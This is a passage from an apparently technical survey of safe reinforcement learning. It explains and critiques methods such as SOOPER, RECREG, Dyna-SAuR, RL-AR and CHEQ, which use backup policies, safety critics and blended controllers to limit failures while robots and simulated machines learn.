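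After training, the same limit applies to the learning policy without the backup, plus a term for how far its training fell short of the optimum. Its return is also close to that of any other policy we might compare it with, such as the best safe one:

shortfall in return ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × probability that the other policy triggers the backup + training shortfall

These limits can be too loose to be useful. At γ = 0.99, an η of only 0.001 allows an extra risk of 0.1. If the critic's estimates can be wrong by 0.01, e is about 0.02 and the allowed extra risk is about 2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit on return can also be too loose. The highest possible return is 100, and if the best policy would trigger the backup with a probability of one half, the shortfall could be the full 100. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the best rewards lie outside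 the region where the backup lets the agent go. Standard algorithms also rarely come with a known limit on the training shortfall.

In simulations, SAILR had far fewer failures during training than three methods based on constrained Markov decision processes. One test used a running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. In one version, a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action replaced the critic. This rule prevented all failures during training, but the learning policy consistently failed when it later ran alone. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably rejected every action in some states, so the learning policy could not avoid triggering it. Versions that looked several steps ahead remained safe.

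### RECREG: certifying actions under the backup

Recovery RL's critic estimates an action's risk as if the learning policy will continue to act. It can therefore rate an action as dangerous because of what the learning policy might do later, even if the backup could safely take over straight afterwards. *RECREG* avoids these unnecessary interventions by estimating the risk of taking the proposed action once and following the backup from then on. It trains the two policies together, and as the backup improves, more of the learning policy's actions are judged safe enough to take.

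A failure also counts in full, no matter how far ahead it is. If the cart is at 29 m, moving at 10 m/s, and holds its speed, the risk is 1 instead of 0.13.

The designer sets a limit on the probability of failure over a whole episode, and the agent divides it among the steps:

budget for step 1 + budget for step 2 + … ≤ total limit

The agent takes the learning policy's action only if its risk is below the budget for that step. Dividing a total limit of 5% equally over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. In a task without a fixed end, the budgets have to shrink. *RECREG* suggests one series that would allow about 3% at the first step, 0.8% at the second and 0.03% at the tenth. Equal budgets tend to be too cautious, so the agent can also carry forward any unused budget, deducting only the immediate risk of each step.

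The main theorem states that the total probability of failure stays within the limit for any learning policy, provided that the backup's own risk from the start is below the limit and the agent can measure risks exactly. The proof uses the fact that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

However, the proof appears to leave out failures that happen while the backup is acting, before the agent accepts a later proposal. Suppose the limit is 5% over ten steps, or 0.5% per step. At the first step, every action has a 4% chance of failure, so the agent rejects the proposal and the backup acts. After that, the backup would be perfectly safe, but the learning policy proposes nine actions that each have a 0.49% chance of failure. The agent accepts all nine, and the total probability of failure is about 8%. The total is at most the backup's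 risk from the start plus the sum of the per-step budgets, here 4% + 5% = 9%. This equals the theorem's limit if the backup is perfectly safe from the start.

The agent can measure the risks in three ways. If it knows the environment's transition probabilities, it can calculate the risks from them and is protected from the first step onward. Otherwise, it can estimate these probabilities by counting what happens after each action, or learn a safety critic directly. The last two methods take time to become reliable.

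For the counting method, the number of times the agent must try every action in every state grows in proportion to

(H / permitted error)² × number of states

where H is the number of steps within which any excessive risk must show itself. With H = 10, a permitted error of 0.01 and 100 states, this comes to 100 million tries per action in each state, leaving out constants and a logarithm. These include the dangerous actions. For the learned critic, the proof gives only an eventual guarantee, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The learning policy then approaches the best policy that respects the step budgets, but a different division of the same total might allow a better one.

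Early in training, the shield can let dangerous actions through. In the convergence proof, all of the backup's failure estimates start at zero, so at first it rates braking and accelerating as equally safe. If a dangerous action earns a high reward before the critic learns to reject it, the learning policy can get stuck proposing it. *RECREG* counters this by giving rejected actions a value of zero, which discourages the learning policy from proposing them again but doesn't prevent the failures that happen before the critic learns to reject them.

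In small test environments, the versions that had to learn the risks usually reached the required probability of safety, with most exceptions in the larger environments. The main results cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they say little about failures early on. A separate comparison gave the agent the exact transition probabilities and tested it against ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the risk among possible next states:

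| Task | Required safety | *RECREG*: safety | *RECREG*: return | ProbShield: safety | ProbShield: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

*RECREG* had the higher return in all four tasks. In media streaming it fell just short of the required safety, but the shortfall was within the reported margin of error.

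A version with neural networks played Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. One safety rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Under this rule, whether a state is safe depends on what happened earlier, so the agent must also track its progress through the rule. Over five runs, this version earned more reward than either of two other safety methods and rarely broke the rules. Another set of rules closely matched good play, and even an agent without a safety method rarely broke them.

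### Varying caution with uncertainty

A critic that underestimates risk causes failures, but one that overestimates it keeps the agent from doing its task. In one of Srinivasan and colleagues' tests, a simulated hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. With the critic, the hand dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but turned it less successfully than an agent without safety constraints.

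Some critics deliberately overestimate costs to be on the safe side. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, argue that this often blurs the difference between safe and dangerous actions, so the policy gets little guidance on how to become safer. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adds caution mainly where the critic has little data and the predicted cost is high. For each stored step, they calculate a score u, which is high if a small change to that step would alter the critic a lot. This is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The weight given to caution is

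log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1)

At u = 0 there is no extra caution. At u = 9 the weight is 2.3, or 4.6 if the predicted cost is above average. The critic also adjusts its least certain predictions towards its more certain predictions for similar states and actions. This makes the estimates more stable, but it could hide a small hazard that the agent has not yet encountered.

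Bethell and colleagues report that their critic reduces safety violations by about 40%. This figure matches a task in which a simulated car presses buttons while avoiding hazards, and it compares their critic with having no safety critic at all. Other critics reduced the cost by slightly more:

| Method | Reward per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 |
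| Critic that overestimates costs | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.01 |

The margins of error on the costs are between 2 and 3, so the three critics are hardly distinguishable on safety. The new critic's advantage is that its agent earned more reward at a similar cost. In a harder version of the task, that agent earned 7.69 at a cost of 6.32, while the ordinary critic's agent earned 2.48 at a cost of 4.04.

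Bethell and colleagues trained a single policy under a cost constraint, without a backup. A selection rule could use the same critic to decide when a backup should take over, but they did not test this. The critic's estimates are most cautious where it has little data, so the backup might act often early in training and less often as data accumulate.

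## Choosing by a model's worst case

An agent can learn a model of how its machine moves and use it to predict what would happen if the backup policy took over. Bastani's shield makes this prediction with an exact model. A learned model has errors, which tend to be largest where the agent has the least data. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) to account for these errors. The agent assumes the worst about them when deciding which policy acts, and favours states where they could be large when choosing what to explore.

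### The pessimistic cost of following the backup

SOOPER's model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and estimates each prediction's epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent collects data. A description of the machine's dynamics is *plausible* if it never differs from the model's prediction by more than the uncertainty multiplied by a factor β. After each episode, the agent retrains the model on all its data and can rule out more descriptions.

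Suppose the agent is unsure how well the cart brakes. The model predicts a deceleration of 2 m/s², but anything from 1.6 to 2.4 m/s² is plausible. From a speed of 4 m/s, the cart needs 4 m to stop at the predicted deceleration and 5 m in the worst case. Once the agent has braked often enough to narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance is about 4.2 m.

The *pessimistic cost* of an action is the highest expected cost, over all plausible descriptions, of taking that action once and following the backup from then on. The agent cannot search through every plausible description, so it uses the model's own prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

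pessimistic cost = expected value of (c₀ + λu₀) + γ(c₁ + λu₁) + γ²(c₂ + λu₂) + …

Here c is the cost at each step, u is the model's uncertainty about that step, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ = 5 and the discounted costs add up to 4. If the discounted uncertainties add up to 0.6, the pessimistic cost is 4 + 3 = 7. If they add up to 1, it is 9. With a large enough λ, the pessimistic cost is always at least as high as the true worst case. The agent can learn the pessimistic cost the way it would learn an ordinary Q-function.

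*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a finite set of sampled models, and the policy must satisfy the constraint in all of them.

### The selection rule

At each step t, the learning policy proposes an action. The agent carries it out only if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic cost of the proposed action < d

where d is the safety budget and the cost so far is the discounted total of the costs that have actually occurred in this episode. Otherwise, the backup acts.

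Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6. With γ = 0.99, the discount γᵗ has fallen to about 0.5 after 69 steps. If the proposed action has a pessimistic cost of 7, the total is 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 9.5, so the learning policy acts. If its pessimistic cost is 9, the total is 10.5, so the backup takes over. Had the cost so far been 2, the second action would give 6.5 and pass. Because the agent tracks actual costs, low costs early in an episode let it later take actions that the backup would avoid.

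As printed, the rule tests every step separately, which suggests that the learning policy could regain control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes. But the proof in the appendix assumes that once the backup takes over, it acts for the rest of the episode, so the learning policy gets no more practice until the next episode. Under Bastani's shield, by contrast, the cart could brake for two steps and then return to the learning policy's actions.

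### What the safety theorem promises

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget d in every episode, including the first. If the first proposal fails the test, the backup runs for the whole episode, and by assumption it stays within the budget. If a proposal passes, the cost so far plus the worst-case cost of switching to the backup afterwards is below d. At the next step, either another proposal passes and the same bound holds, or the backup takes over, and the previous test already counted its future cost.

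This reasoning works if each action has only one possible result. The theorem also covers random disturbances, but the proof appears to have a gap in that case. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the budget is 0.01, and the agent knows the dynamics exactly. The learning policy always proposes an action with a 0.9% chance of a crash, and the backup would be perfectly safe afterwards. At every step before a crash, the cost so far is 0 and the predicted cost is at most 0.009, so every proposal passes. Over 100 steps, the probability of a crash is about 60%, and the expected cost is about 0.4 even with a discount of 0.99 per step, which is forty times the budget.

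The proof averages over the good and bad results of each action, but the selection rule counts only costs that have occurred. An agent that takes a risk and incurs no cost therefore still has its full budget for the next risk. *RECREG* avoids this by deducting the risk of each accepted action from the budget, whether or not anything goes wrong. The problem should be smaller when costs build up gradually, for example when a robot incurs a small cost at every step at which a joint moves too fast, because the running total then rises early enough for the backup policy to take over.

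### Training inside the model

The agent trains its learning policy on simulated runs in the learned model, where failures do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the selection rule would switch to the backup. The agent then receives a final reward equal to the backup's pessimistic value, the lowest return the backup could earn from that state under any plausible description of the machine.

Suppose the learning policy has earned 3 when the backup takes over, and the backup's discounted pessimistic value is 5, so the run is worth 8. The agent will prefer a route that earns 10 without calling the backup, but not one that earns 7. SAILR gives a fixed reward of −1 when the backup takes over, so it discourages the learning policy from calling even a backup that does the task well.

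The final reward is never higher than what the backup will earn, so the policy's return on the real machine is at least as high as its return in the version of the task that ends early. The agent can also use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because the early endings replace an explicit cost constraint.

### Enlarging the set of safe policies

At first, the agent can use only policies that stay within the budget under every plausible description of the machine. The best policy may be safe on the real machine but fall outside this set, because the agent does not yet know enough to rule out the descriptions under which that policy would exceed the budget. If the agent only searches for higher rewards within the set, it may never collect the data needed to enlarge the set.

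In the cart example, the agent earns reward for moving towards the wall, so it has little reason to brake early. But it has to brake to find out how well the brakes work. With a worst-case deceleration of 1.6 m/s², it can hold a speed of 4 m/s for another half second only if it is at least 7 m from the wall. With a worst-case deceleration of 1.9 m/s², 6.2 m is enough. A few early stops would therefore earn less reward but let it drive closer to the wall later.

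Earlier methods often dealt with this in two phases. The agent first collected data without regard to reward, in order to enlarge the safe set, and then looked for the best policy within it. Wendl and colleagues object that the agent has to train an extra policy for the first phase and may earn very little until it is over. SOOPER uses one objective throughout. At every simulated step, the agent receives

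reward + (λ_explore + λ_expand) × uncertainty

The first weight encourages exploration to find better rewards, and the second encourages exploration to enlarge the safe set. Both multiply the same uncertainty, so in practice they form one bonus with a combined weight.

### The theorem on lost reward

The second theorem concerns the *cumulative regret*, which is the total return that the agent loses over N episodes compared with always using the best safe policy. Leaving out constants, it is at most

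Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ, the *maximal information gain*, measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. It grows with the number of episodes.

To prove this, Wendl and colleagues split the loss in each episode into two parts. One part arises because the backup would interrupt even the best policy while the model is uncertain. The other arises because the learning policy is not yet the best one for the modified task. They show that both parts are at most a constant times the model's total uncertainty along the agent's actual path. The bonus sends the agent towards uncertain states, and the data it collects there reduce the uncertainty. If the dynamics are smooth enough, this total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss approaches zero.

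If Γ stayed constant, going from 100 to 10,000 episodes would cut the limit on the average loss to a tenth. But if Γ doubles over that range, Γ^(7/2) grows about elevenfold and the limit rises slightly. The limit approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly N^(1/7).

The constants can be enormous. The proof requires the backup's actions to vary randomly, so that its data also provide information about the actions the best policy would take. If a machine has a single control that runs from −1 to 1 and the backup's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, one of the constants contains the factor e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, and so does the theoretical value of λ_expand. A bonus that large would outweigh any reward, so a practical agent needs a much smaller one.

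The theorem also assumes that the backup's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's in any state. Otherwise, the agent may be unable to reach the best policy because it could not safely hand over to the backup along the way. According to Wendl and colleagues, the agent then converges to the best of the policies from which a safe handover is possible.

### Testing the assumptions

Both theorems require a *calibrated* model, meaning that with high probability, the true dynamics lie within the model's margins for every state and action at once. This is hard to check because the margins matter most where the agent has no data. If they are too narrow there, the pessimistic cost can be too low, and the learning policy can act when it should not.

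One way to set such margins is to compare the model's predictions with results on data it has not seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* uses *conformal prediction* to decide when a robot's model is too uncertain to trust. Conformal prediction chooses a threshold from the spread of errors on held-out data. It assumes that later data resemble the held-out data, but an exploring agent seeks out states that differ from them.

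SOOPER's theorems also require known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change from one state to the next. Engineers could probably work these out for the cart. A walking robot's leg changes speed almost instantly when its foot hits the ground, so a valid limit would have to be very large. The agent uses these limits to set β, and if β is too low, the true dynamics can fall outside the margins.

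The backup has to stay within the budget under every description of the machine that was plausible before learning began. Designers can make this easier by starting with a narrow set of descriptions, but then none of them may fit the real machine. With a wide set, there may be no backup that is safe under every description and still does anything useful.

Finally, both theorems assume separate episodes, with a reset to a new starting state after each one. This is practical for a toy car that somebody can put back at the start, but not for a chemical plant. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems, learning from a single continuous run and limiting the probability of entering particular states. Solving the second would come closer to a guarantee against crashing.

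### The neural-network version

The theory describes the dynamics with a kernel, a measure of how similar two situations are, as Gaussian processes do. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) point out that a related family of safety methods is hard to apply to larger problems because it relies on Gaussian processes or physical equations. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead use an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction. The more the networks disagree, the higher the estimated uncertainty. They report that these estimates were reliable in practice, but this isn't guaranteed, because networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake.

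The penalty for uncertainty is another difference. In the theory, λ is

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β / noise

where C is at least the highest possible cost per step, n is the number of state variables, and noise is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 1 and noise of 0.1, λ is 2,970. An uncertainty of only 0.01 at a single step would then add about 30 to the pessimistic cost. With a budget of 10, the backup would almost always be in control. In the experiments λ is a setting to choose, and a lower value gives up the proof that the pessimistic cost covers the worst case.

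The agent also learns the reward and cost functions, which the main theorems assume are known. An appendix extends the theory to learned functions by adding the uncertainty about them to the predicted costs and rewards. Each training round uses a fixed number of updates, so the agent only approximates the policy and pessimistic costs that the theorems require. The experiments also measure undiscounted costs, whereas the theorems limit discounted ones.

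### Experiments in simulation

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the backup:

- swinging up a pole on a cart without leaving part of the track
- walking with a two-legged robot without moving its joints too fast
- walking with a humanoid without bending its joints too far
- driving a small robot to a goal among hazards
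- driving a race car around obstacles

The differences included the length of the pole, the friction under the humanoid's feet and the strength of the motors. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground. The researchers trained the backups with the disagreement penalty from *SPiDR*.

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, starting all four from the same policy on each task. CRPO and the primal-dual method search for a policy that satisfies a cost constraint but do not guarantee that the constraint will hold during training. Each method had five runs per task, and the researchers averaged costs over 128 episodes at a time. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, though individual episodes may have exceeded it. Its final reward matched or exceeded that of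 every other method that also stayed within the budget.

In another version of the pole task, the agent received only three consecutive greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. An image-processing network from the backup's training converted these images into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned its model on those numbers. SOOPER stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward.

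The backup can also come from stored data. For one navigation task, the researchers trained a cautious backup on 2 million recorded steps, penalizing actions that the data barely covered. SOOPER then improved on it in the simulator, stayed within the budget and collected more reward than the other methods.

### The race car

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and delays in the motors and motion-tracking cameras made this harder. The backup came from a simulator based on the car's physics, and SOOPER then learned on the real car in five separate runs. By the end, the reward was roughly twice the backup's, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

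The car was allowed to touch the tyres. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy at impact, so faster crashes counted for more, and leaving the driving area added a further cost. This is a sensible definition of safety for a toy car, but the result shows only that SOOPER can limit the total damage on a real machine, which is easier than preventing every collision.

Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a backup trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved while keeping within the budget. The recordings came from the first test's backup, which was already cautious.

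### Which parts matter

The researchers also removed or changed parts of the algorithm. Without the early endings in simulation, the learning policy got no signal that it was triggering the backup, and it kept incurring high costs on the pole and race-car tasks. With the early endings, it triggered the backup less and less often as training went on.

In a navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. One agent used SOOPER with a backup trained on the larger goal, and another used SAILR with a backup that only braked. Both learning policies started as copies of the policy trained on the larger goal, and SOOPER learned faster. When the learning policy started from scratch, it did not master the task within 200 episodes, even with SOOPER and the trained backup. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore came from starting with a policy already trained on the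 easier task. The first two agents differed in both algorithm and backup, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed.

A larger penalty for uncertainty made SOOPER stay within the budget more reliably but earn less reward. The exploration bonus worked best at an intermediate size, because the agent didn't enlarge the safe set enough when the bonus was too small and spent its time on uncertain states instead of the task when it was too large. Three backups with different levels of caution all led to good final policies.

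The researchers also disturbed every action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. The backups had not been trained with these disturbances, but the average cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks. This is some evidence that the gap in the safety proof did little harm here. It is weaker evidence for tasks in which a single rare failure uses up the whole budget.

Another variant kept the selection rule but trained the learning policy with CRPO. It was also safe, but it learned more slowly and collected less reward. The selection rule can therefore keep other learning algorithms safe, and ending episodes early and adding the bonus account for much of SOOPER's reward.

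### Dyna-SAuR: learning the filter from data

SOOPER needs a safe backup policy before it starts. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that needs only a definition of failure and a set of recorded data. Instead of using a backup policy, the agent learns a *safety filter*, which changes each proposed action as little as possible to make it acceptable. The learning policy influences every step, and its actions are used unchanged whenever they are acceptable.

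The filter has to keep the machine away from failures and from states and actions where the model is too uncertain. The agent trains the filter entirely in the learned model. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is safe and certain. A failure or a step into an uncertain region gives a reward of −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99, and ends the simulated run. A further penalty discourages the filter from rejecting more actions than necessary.

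For each state, the filter draws a boundary through the range of possible actions and allows only those on one side. For the cart, a single number u is enough to set this boundary. If actions run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration), the sign of u determines which side is allowed, and its size determines how strict the limit is. At u = −0.25, the filter allows everything up to half acceleration. At u = −0.75, it requires at least half braking, so if the learning policy proposes full acceleration, the agent carries out half braking, the closest allowed action.

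Training goes in rounds:

1. The agent trains an ensemble of neural networks on all its data.
2. It trains a new filter in this model until the filter stops improving.
3. It trains a new learning policy with the filter switched on, both in the model and for 40,000 steps on the machine itself. Every correction by the filter reduces the reward, which teaches the policy to propose acceptable actions.
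4. It adds the new data and starts again.

As data accumulate, the region where the model is certain grows, and the next filter can be less restrictive. SOOPER adds uncertainty to the predicted cost, so the learning policy can enter an uncertain state if enough of the budget is left. Dyna-SAuR treats uncertainty above a threshold as a failure, regardless of how much reward lies beyond the uncertain region.

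Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation, with ten runs per task. In the first task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a point near the end of its track without letting it tilt more than 0.42 radians (about 24°). The initial data came from a different part of the track, so the certain region had to grow a lot before the cart could reach the goal. It did so with at most one failure per run. In the second task, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six motors had to move forward while staying upright and within a range of heights. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of three other methods. It earned the most reward of the safety methods on the first task and about as much as the best of them on the second. A similar algorithm without any safety mechanism earned more on both.

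These failure counts exclude the collection of the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The researchers collected this data without any safety constraint, using controllers that could balance the cart and the walker, but adding noise to the controllers' actions and replacing every second action with a random one. The comparison is fair to the other methods because they received the same data or the same number of uncounted practice steps. But someone with a real walking robot would need 100 times as much initial data as the robot collects in one round of training, and the robot would probably fall many times if the data were collected this way. Eisele and colleagues say that records from any other policy could replace this data if they cover enough different actions.

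Dyna-SAuR has no theorem like SOOPER's. Its safety depends on the model being accurate wherever it is certain, which the researchers checked for the cart. They compared predictions by the models from the first five rounds of one run with the simulator's results, trying 32 actions in every state of two 6,561-state grids. Wherever a model was classed as certain, its one-step error was below 0.01. The models were also accurate in a much larger region than the one classed as certain, so the filter was stricter than necessary.

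The check covered two slices of a task with only four state variables. For the walker, the region of certainty grew less and the reward stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues list exploration in such larger problems as a limitation of the method. Training is also slow because the agent starts each filter from scratch. Training one filter took about 40 minutes for the cart and seven hours for the walker.

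## Blending the two policies and limiting how far the new one departs

An agent can blend its policies in a weighted average, with the selection weight w as the backup's share, so that the learning policy can take over gradually. A fixed weight forces a compromise between safety during training and final performance. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024) tested fixed weights on a simulated race car in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*. With equal shares, the car left the track less often during training than when the learning policy had a larger share, but it ended up slower. Other methods therefore change the weight from state to state, or replace the average with a different limit on how far the learning policy can depart from the backup.

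### RL-AR: training a network to set the weight

*Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) presents RL-AR, an algorithm designed for systems in which even the first failure is unacceptable. One example is choosing drug doses for a new patient. Doctors can build a rough model from other patients' records, but the new patient may respond differently.

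The backup in RL-AR uses *model predictive control*. At each step, it uses the rough model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost among those whose predicted states are all safe. It proposes the first action of that sequence and plans again at the next step. In a task of controlling blood glucose with insulin, each plan covers 100 steps of ten minutes, or almost 17 hours. The learning policy uses no model. The agent trains it on data from the real system with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm.

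A small neural network called the *focus module* takes the state and outputs w. Tian and colleagues first train it to output at least 0.999 in every state. If actions range from −1 to 1, the learning policy can then change the action by at most 0.002. As data come in, the agent adjusts the module towards

the w between 0 and 1 with the largest Q(s, w × backup's action + (1 − w) × learning policy's action)

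Suppose the blended action has a Q-value of 4 at w = 1, 5 at w = 0.5 and 3 at w = 0. Each update then lowers w slightly towards 0.5. If the learning policy later finds an action with a Q-value of 7, w can continue to fall towards 0. w changes slowly because the module's learning rate is a sixtieth of the learning policy's.

This rule does not measure danger or count visits to a state. Tian and colleagues point out that rarely visited states, where Q-values are often too high, seldom appear in the training data and so have little influence on the module. But a single network sets the weight for all states, so lowering w in familiar states could also lower it in unfamiliar ones.

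They prove that if the learning policy converges to a unique best policy, the best weight is 0, so the backup does not hold back the final result. Another theorem limits the difference between the agent's return and the backup's, in proportion to

(1 − w) × (difference between the two policies' actions)

As printed, this limit uses only the weight w in the current state, which is not enough. If w is 1 now and 0 from the next step on, the formula gives a difference of zero even though the learning policy chooses every later action. Using the lowest weight across all states would fix this. Even then, the theorem limits only lost return, so it covers failures only to the extent that they lower the reward.

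### RL-AR's results

Tian and colleagues simulated two blood glucose tasks, a chemical reactor and a cart with a pole, and gave the backup a model with wrong parameters in each. They counted failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Glucose, insulin only | Glucose, insulin and glucagon | Chemical reactor | Cart with pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
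| Backup alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic alone | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Learned correction added to the backup | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The backup was already safe enough for these tasks, so the test was whether a learning policy could improve on it without causing failures. RL-AR did, and its final return was about the same as soft actor-critic's on the cart and higher on the other three tasks. The method in the last row also started from a model predictive controller but caused failures, which suggests that how RL-AR combines the policies matters.

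The safety limits were very wide, however. In the glucose tasks, the large penalty for failure applies only below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL, whereas doctors treat a level below 54 as serious. An episode without a failure could therefore have harmed a real patient. Five runs without a failure are also too few to rule out failures in up to 45% of training runs, by the same calculation as for García and Fernández's helicopter.

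Tian and colleagues tested how wrong the backup's model could be by varying two parameters of the simulated patient. Failures began when both parameters were at most three eighths of their values in the model, and the backup caused all of them. The focus module then quickly lowered the backup's weight, and the learning policy corrected the problem. Because this correction follows a failure, it is useful for a machine that can be restarted but comes too late to protect a patient.

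### Bayesian Controller Fusion: weighting by certainty

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, set the weight by comparing how certain the two policies are. Each policy gives a normal distribution over actions. The mean is its preferred action, and the standard deviation expresses its uncertainty. The designer chooses the backup's standard deviation, while the learning policy's comes from an ensemble of policy networks. The agent multiplies the two distributions, so an action is likely only if it is reasonably likely under both. The backup's share of the combined mean is

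w = (learning policy's standard deviation)² / [(backup's standard deviation)² + (learning policy's standard deviation)²]

Suppose the backup has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the learning policy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Then

w = 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8

combined mean = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

If practice reduces the learning policy's standard deviation to 0.1, w falls to 0.2 and the combined mean rises to 0.8. In an unfamiliar state where the standard deviation is 2, w is 0.99 and the agent follows the backup policy almost exactly. Each part of an action, such as steering or throttle, has its own weight.

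The combined standard deviation in the first example is 0.18, lower than that of either policy. Multiplying two normal distributions always has this effect, however far apart their means are. In this example, the two policies' preferred actions are five of the backup's standard deviations apart. Such a conflict could be a reason for caution, but the formula still reduces the uncertainty.

Rana and colleagues tested the method on robot navigation and on a reaching task for a robot arm, and also moved policies from simulation to real robots. The agent learned faster with a backup than without one, and eventually performed much better than the backup. Rana and colleagues assume that the backup avoids risk, and the designer has to choose the backup's standard deviation well. When Cramer and colleagues used the method for their race car, a standard deviation of 6 made learning stable but gave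 the learning policy nearly all the weight, and the car often left the track.

### CHEQ: weighting by disagreement about returns

Cramer and colleagues' own method, CHEQ, trains five Q-functions on partly different data. At each step, the agent calculates the standard deviation u of their five estimates for the learning policy's action. This is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, like the disagreement between models in SOOPER, but it concerns future reward instead of the machine's next state. In the race-car experiments, the weight was

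- 0 if u was below 0.03
- 0.8 × (u − 0.03) / 0.12 if u was between 0.03 and 0.15
- 0.8 if u was above 0.15

At u = 0.09, for example, w is 0.4. The agent uses this weight at the next step.

The learning policy keeps a share of 20% even when the Q-functions disagree strongly, and this can spoil a recovery. Suppose the cart is 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s. The backup calls for full braking at 2 m/s², which would stop the cart with a metre to spare. If the learning policy calls for full acceleration, the blend brakes at only

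0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 m/s²

The cart now needs 6.7 m to stop, and hits the wall at 2 m/s.

Disagreement among the Q-functions, like distance from known states, is not the same as danger. If all five correctly predict a crash, u is low and the learning policy gets full control.

The learning policy receives the current weight as an input, because the same proposal has different effects at different weights. Cramer and colleagues demonstrated this with a pole on a cart and a deliberately bad backup that always pushed left. An agent that learned from the combined actions learned that an upright pole needs no force, so it proposed none. After blending, the cart still moved left and the pole fell. An agent that learned from its own proposals learned to push right. When the weight changed during training, only an agent that could also observe the weight succeeded.

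On the race track, the backup followed the centre line at up to 8 m/s and never left the track. CHEQ learned to drive faster. A version that updated its networks 20 times per step left the track fewer than 20 times per training run on average, over ten runs. Cramer and colleagues then tested the ten trained agents on ten new tracks. The version with 20 updates per step completed 95 of the 100 attempts, and a version with one update per step completed 97. The backup completed all 100, but more slowly.

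In the failed attempts, the Q-functions disagreed as they should have and the backup received more weight, but by then the car was in a state from which this backup could not keep it on the track. Cramer and colleagues had weakened the backup's braking at high speed so that it would not brake too sharply after a handover.

### CHEQ on a real robot

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (*CHEQ-ing the Box*, 2025) used the method to train a real robot arm to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge. The arm had to press with a steady force of 5 newtons and move at 5 cm/s. The backup policy followed a planned path with fixed stiffness settings, which determine how strongly the arm resists being pushed off course. The learning policy could change both the path and the stiffness.

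In simulation, CHEQ had 56 failures during training, compared with more than 6,000 for soft actor-critic without safety limits. A failure meant exceeding a limit on force, speed, position or orientation. When soft actor-critic had to stop each episode at the first violation, as CHEQ did, it never learned the task properly.

On the real arm, CHEQ overtook the untuned backup after 6,500 steps. After 250,000 steps and eight hours of training, it polished well and had failed five times. The learning policy's weight was then only about 0.2, so the final behaviour was mostly the backup's, with a small learned adjustment. Training for longer didn't help. Whenever the weight rose, performance fell until the learning policy had learned to act at the new value.

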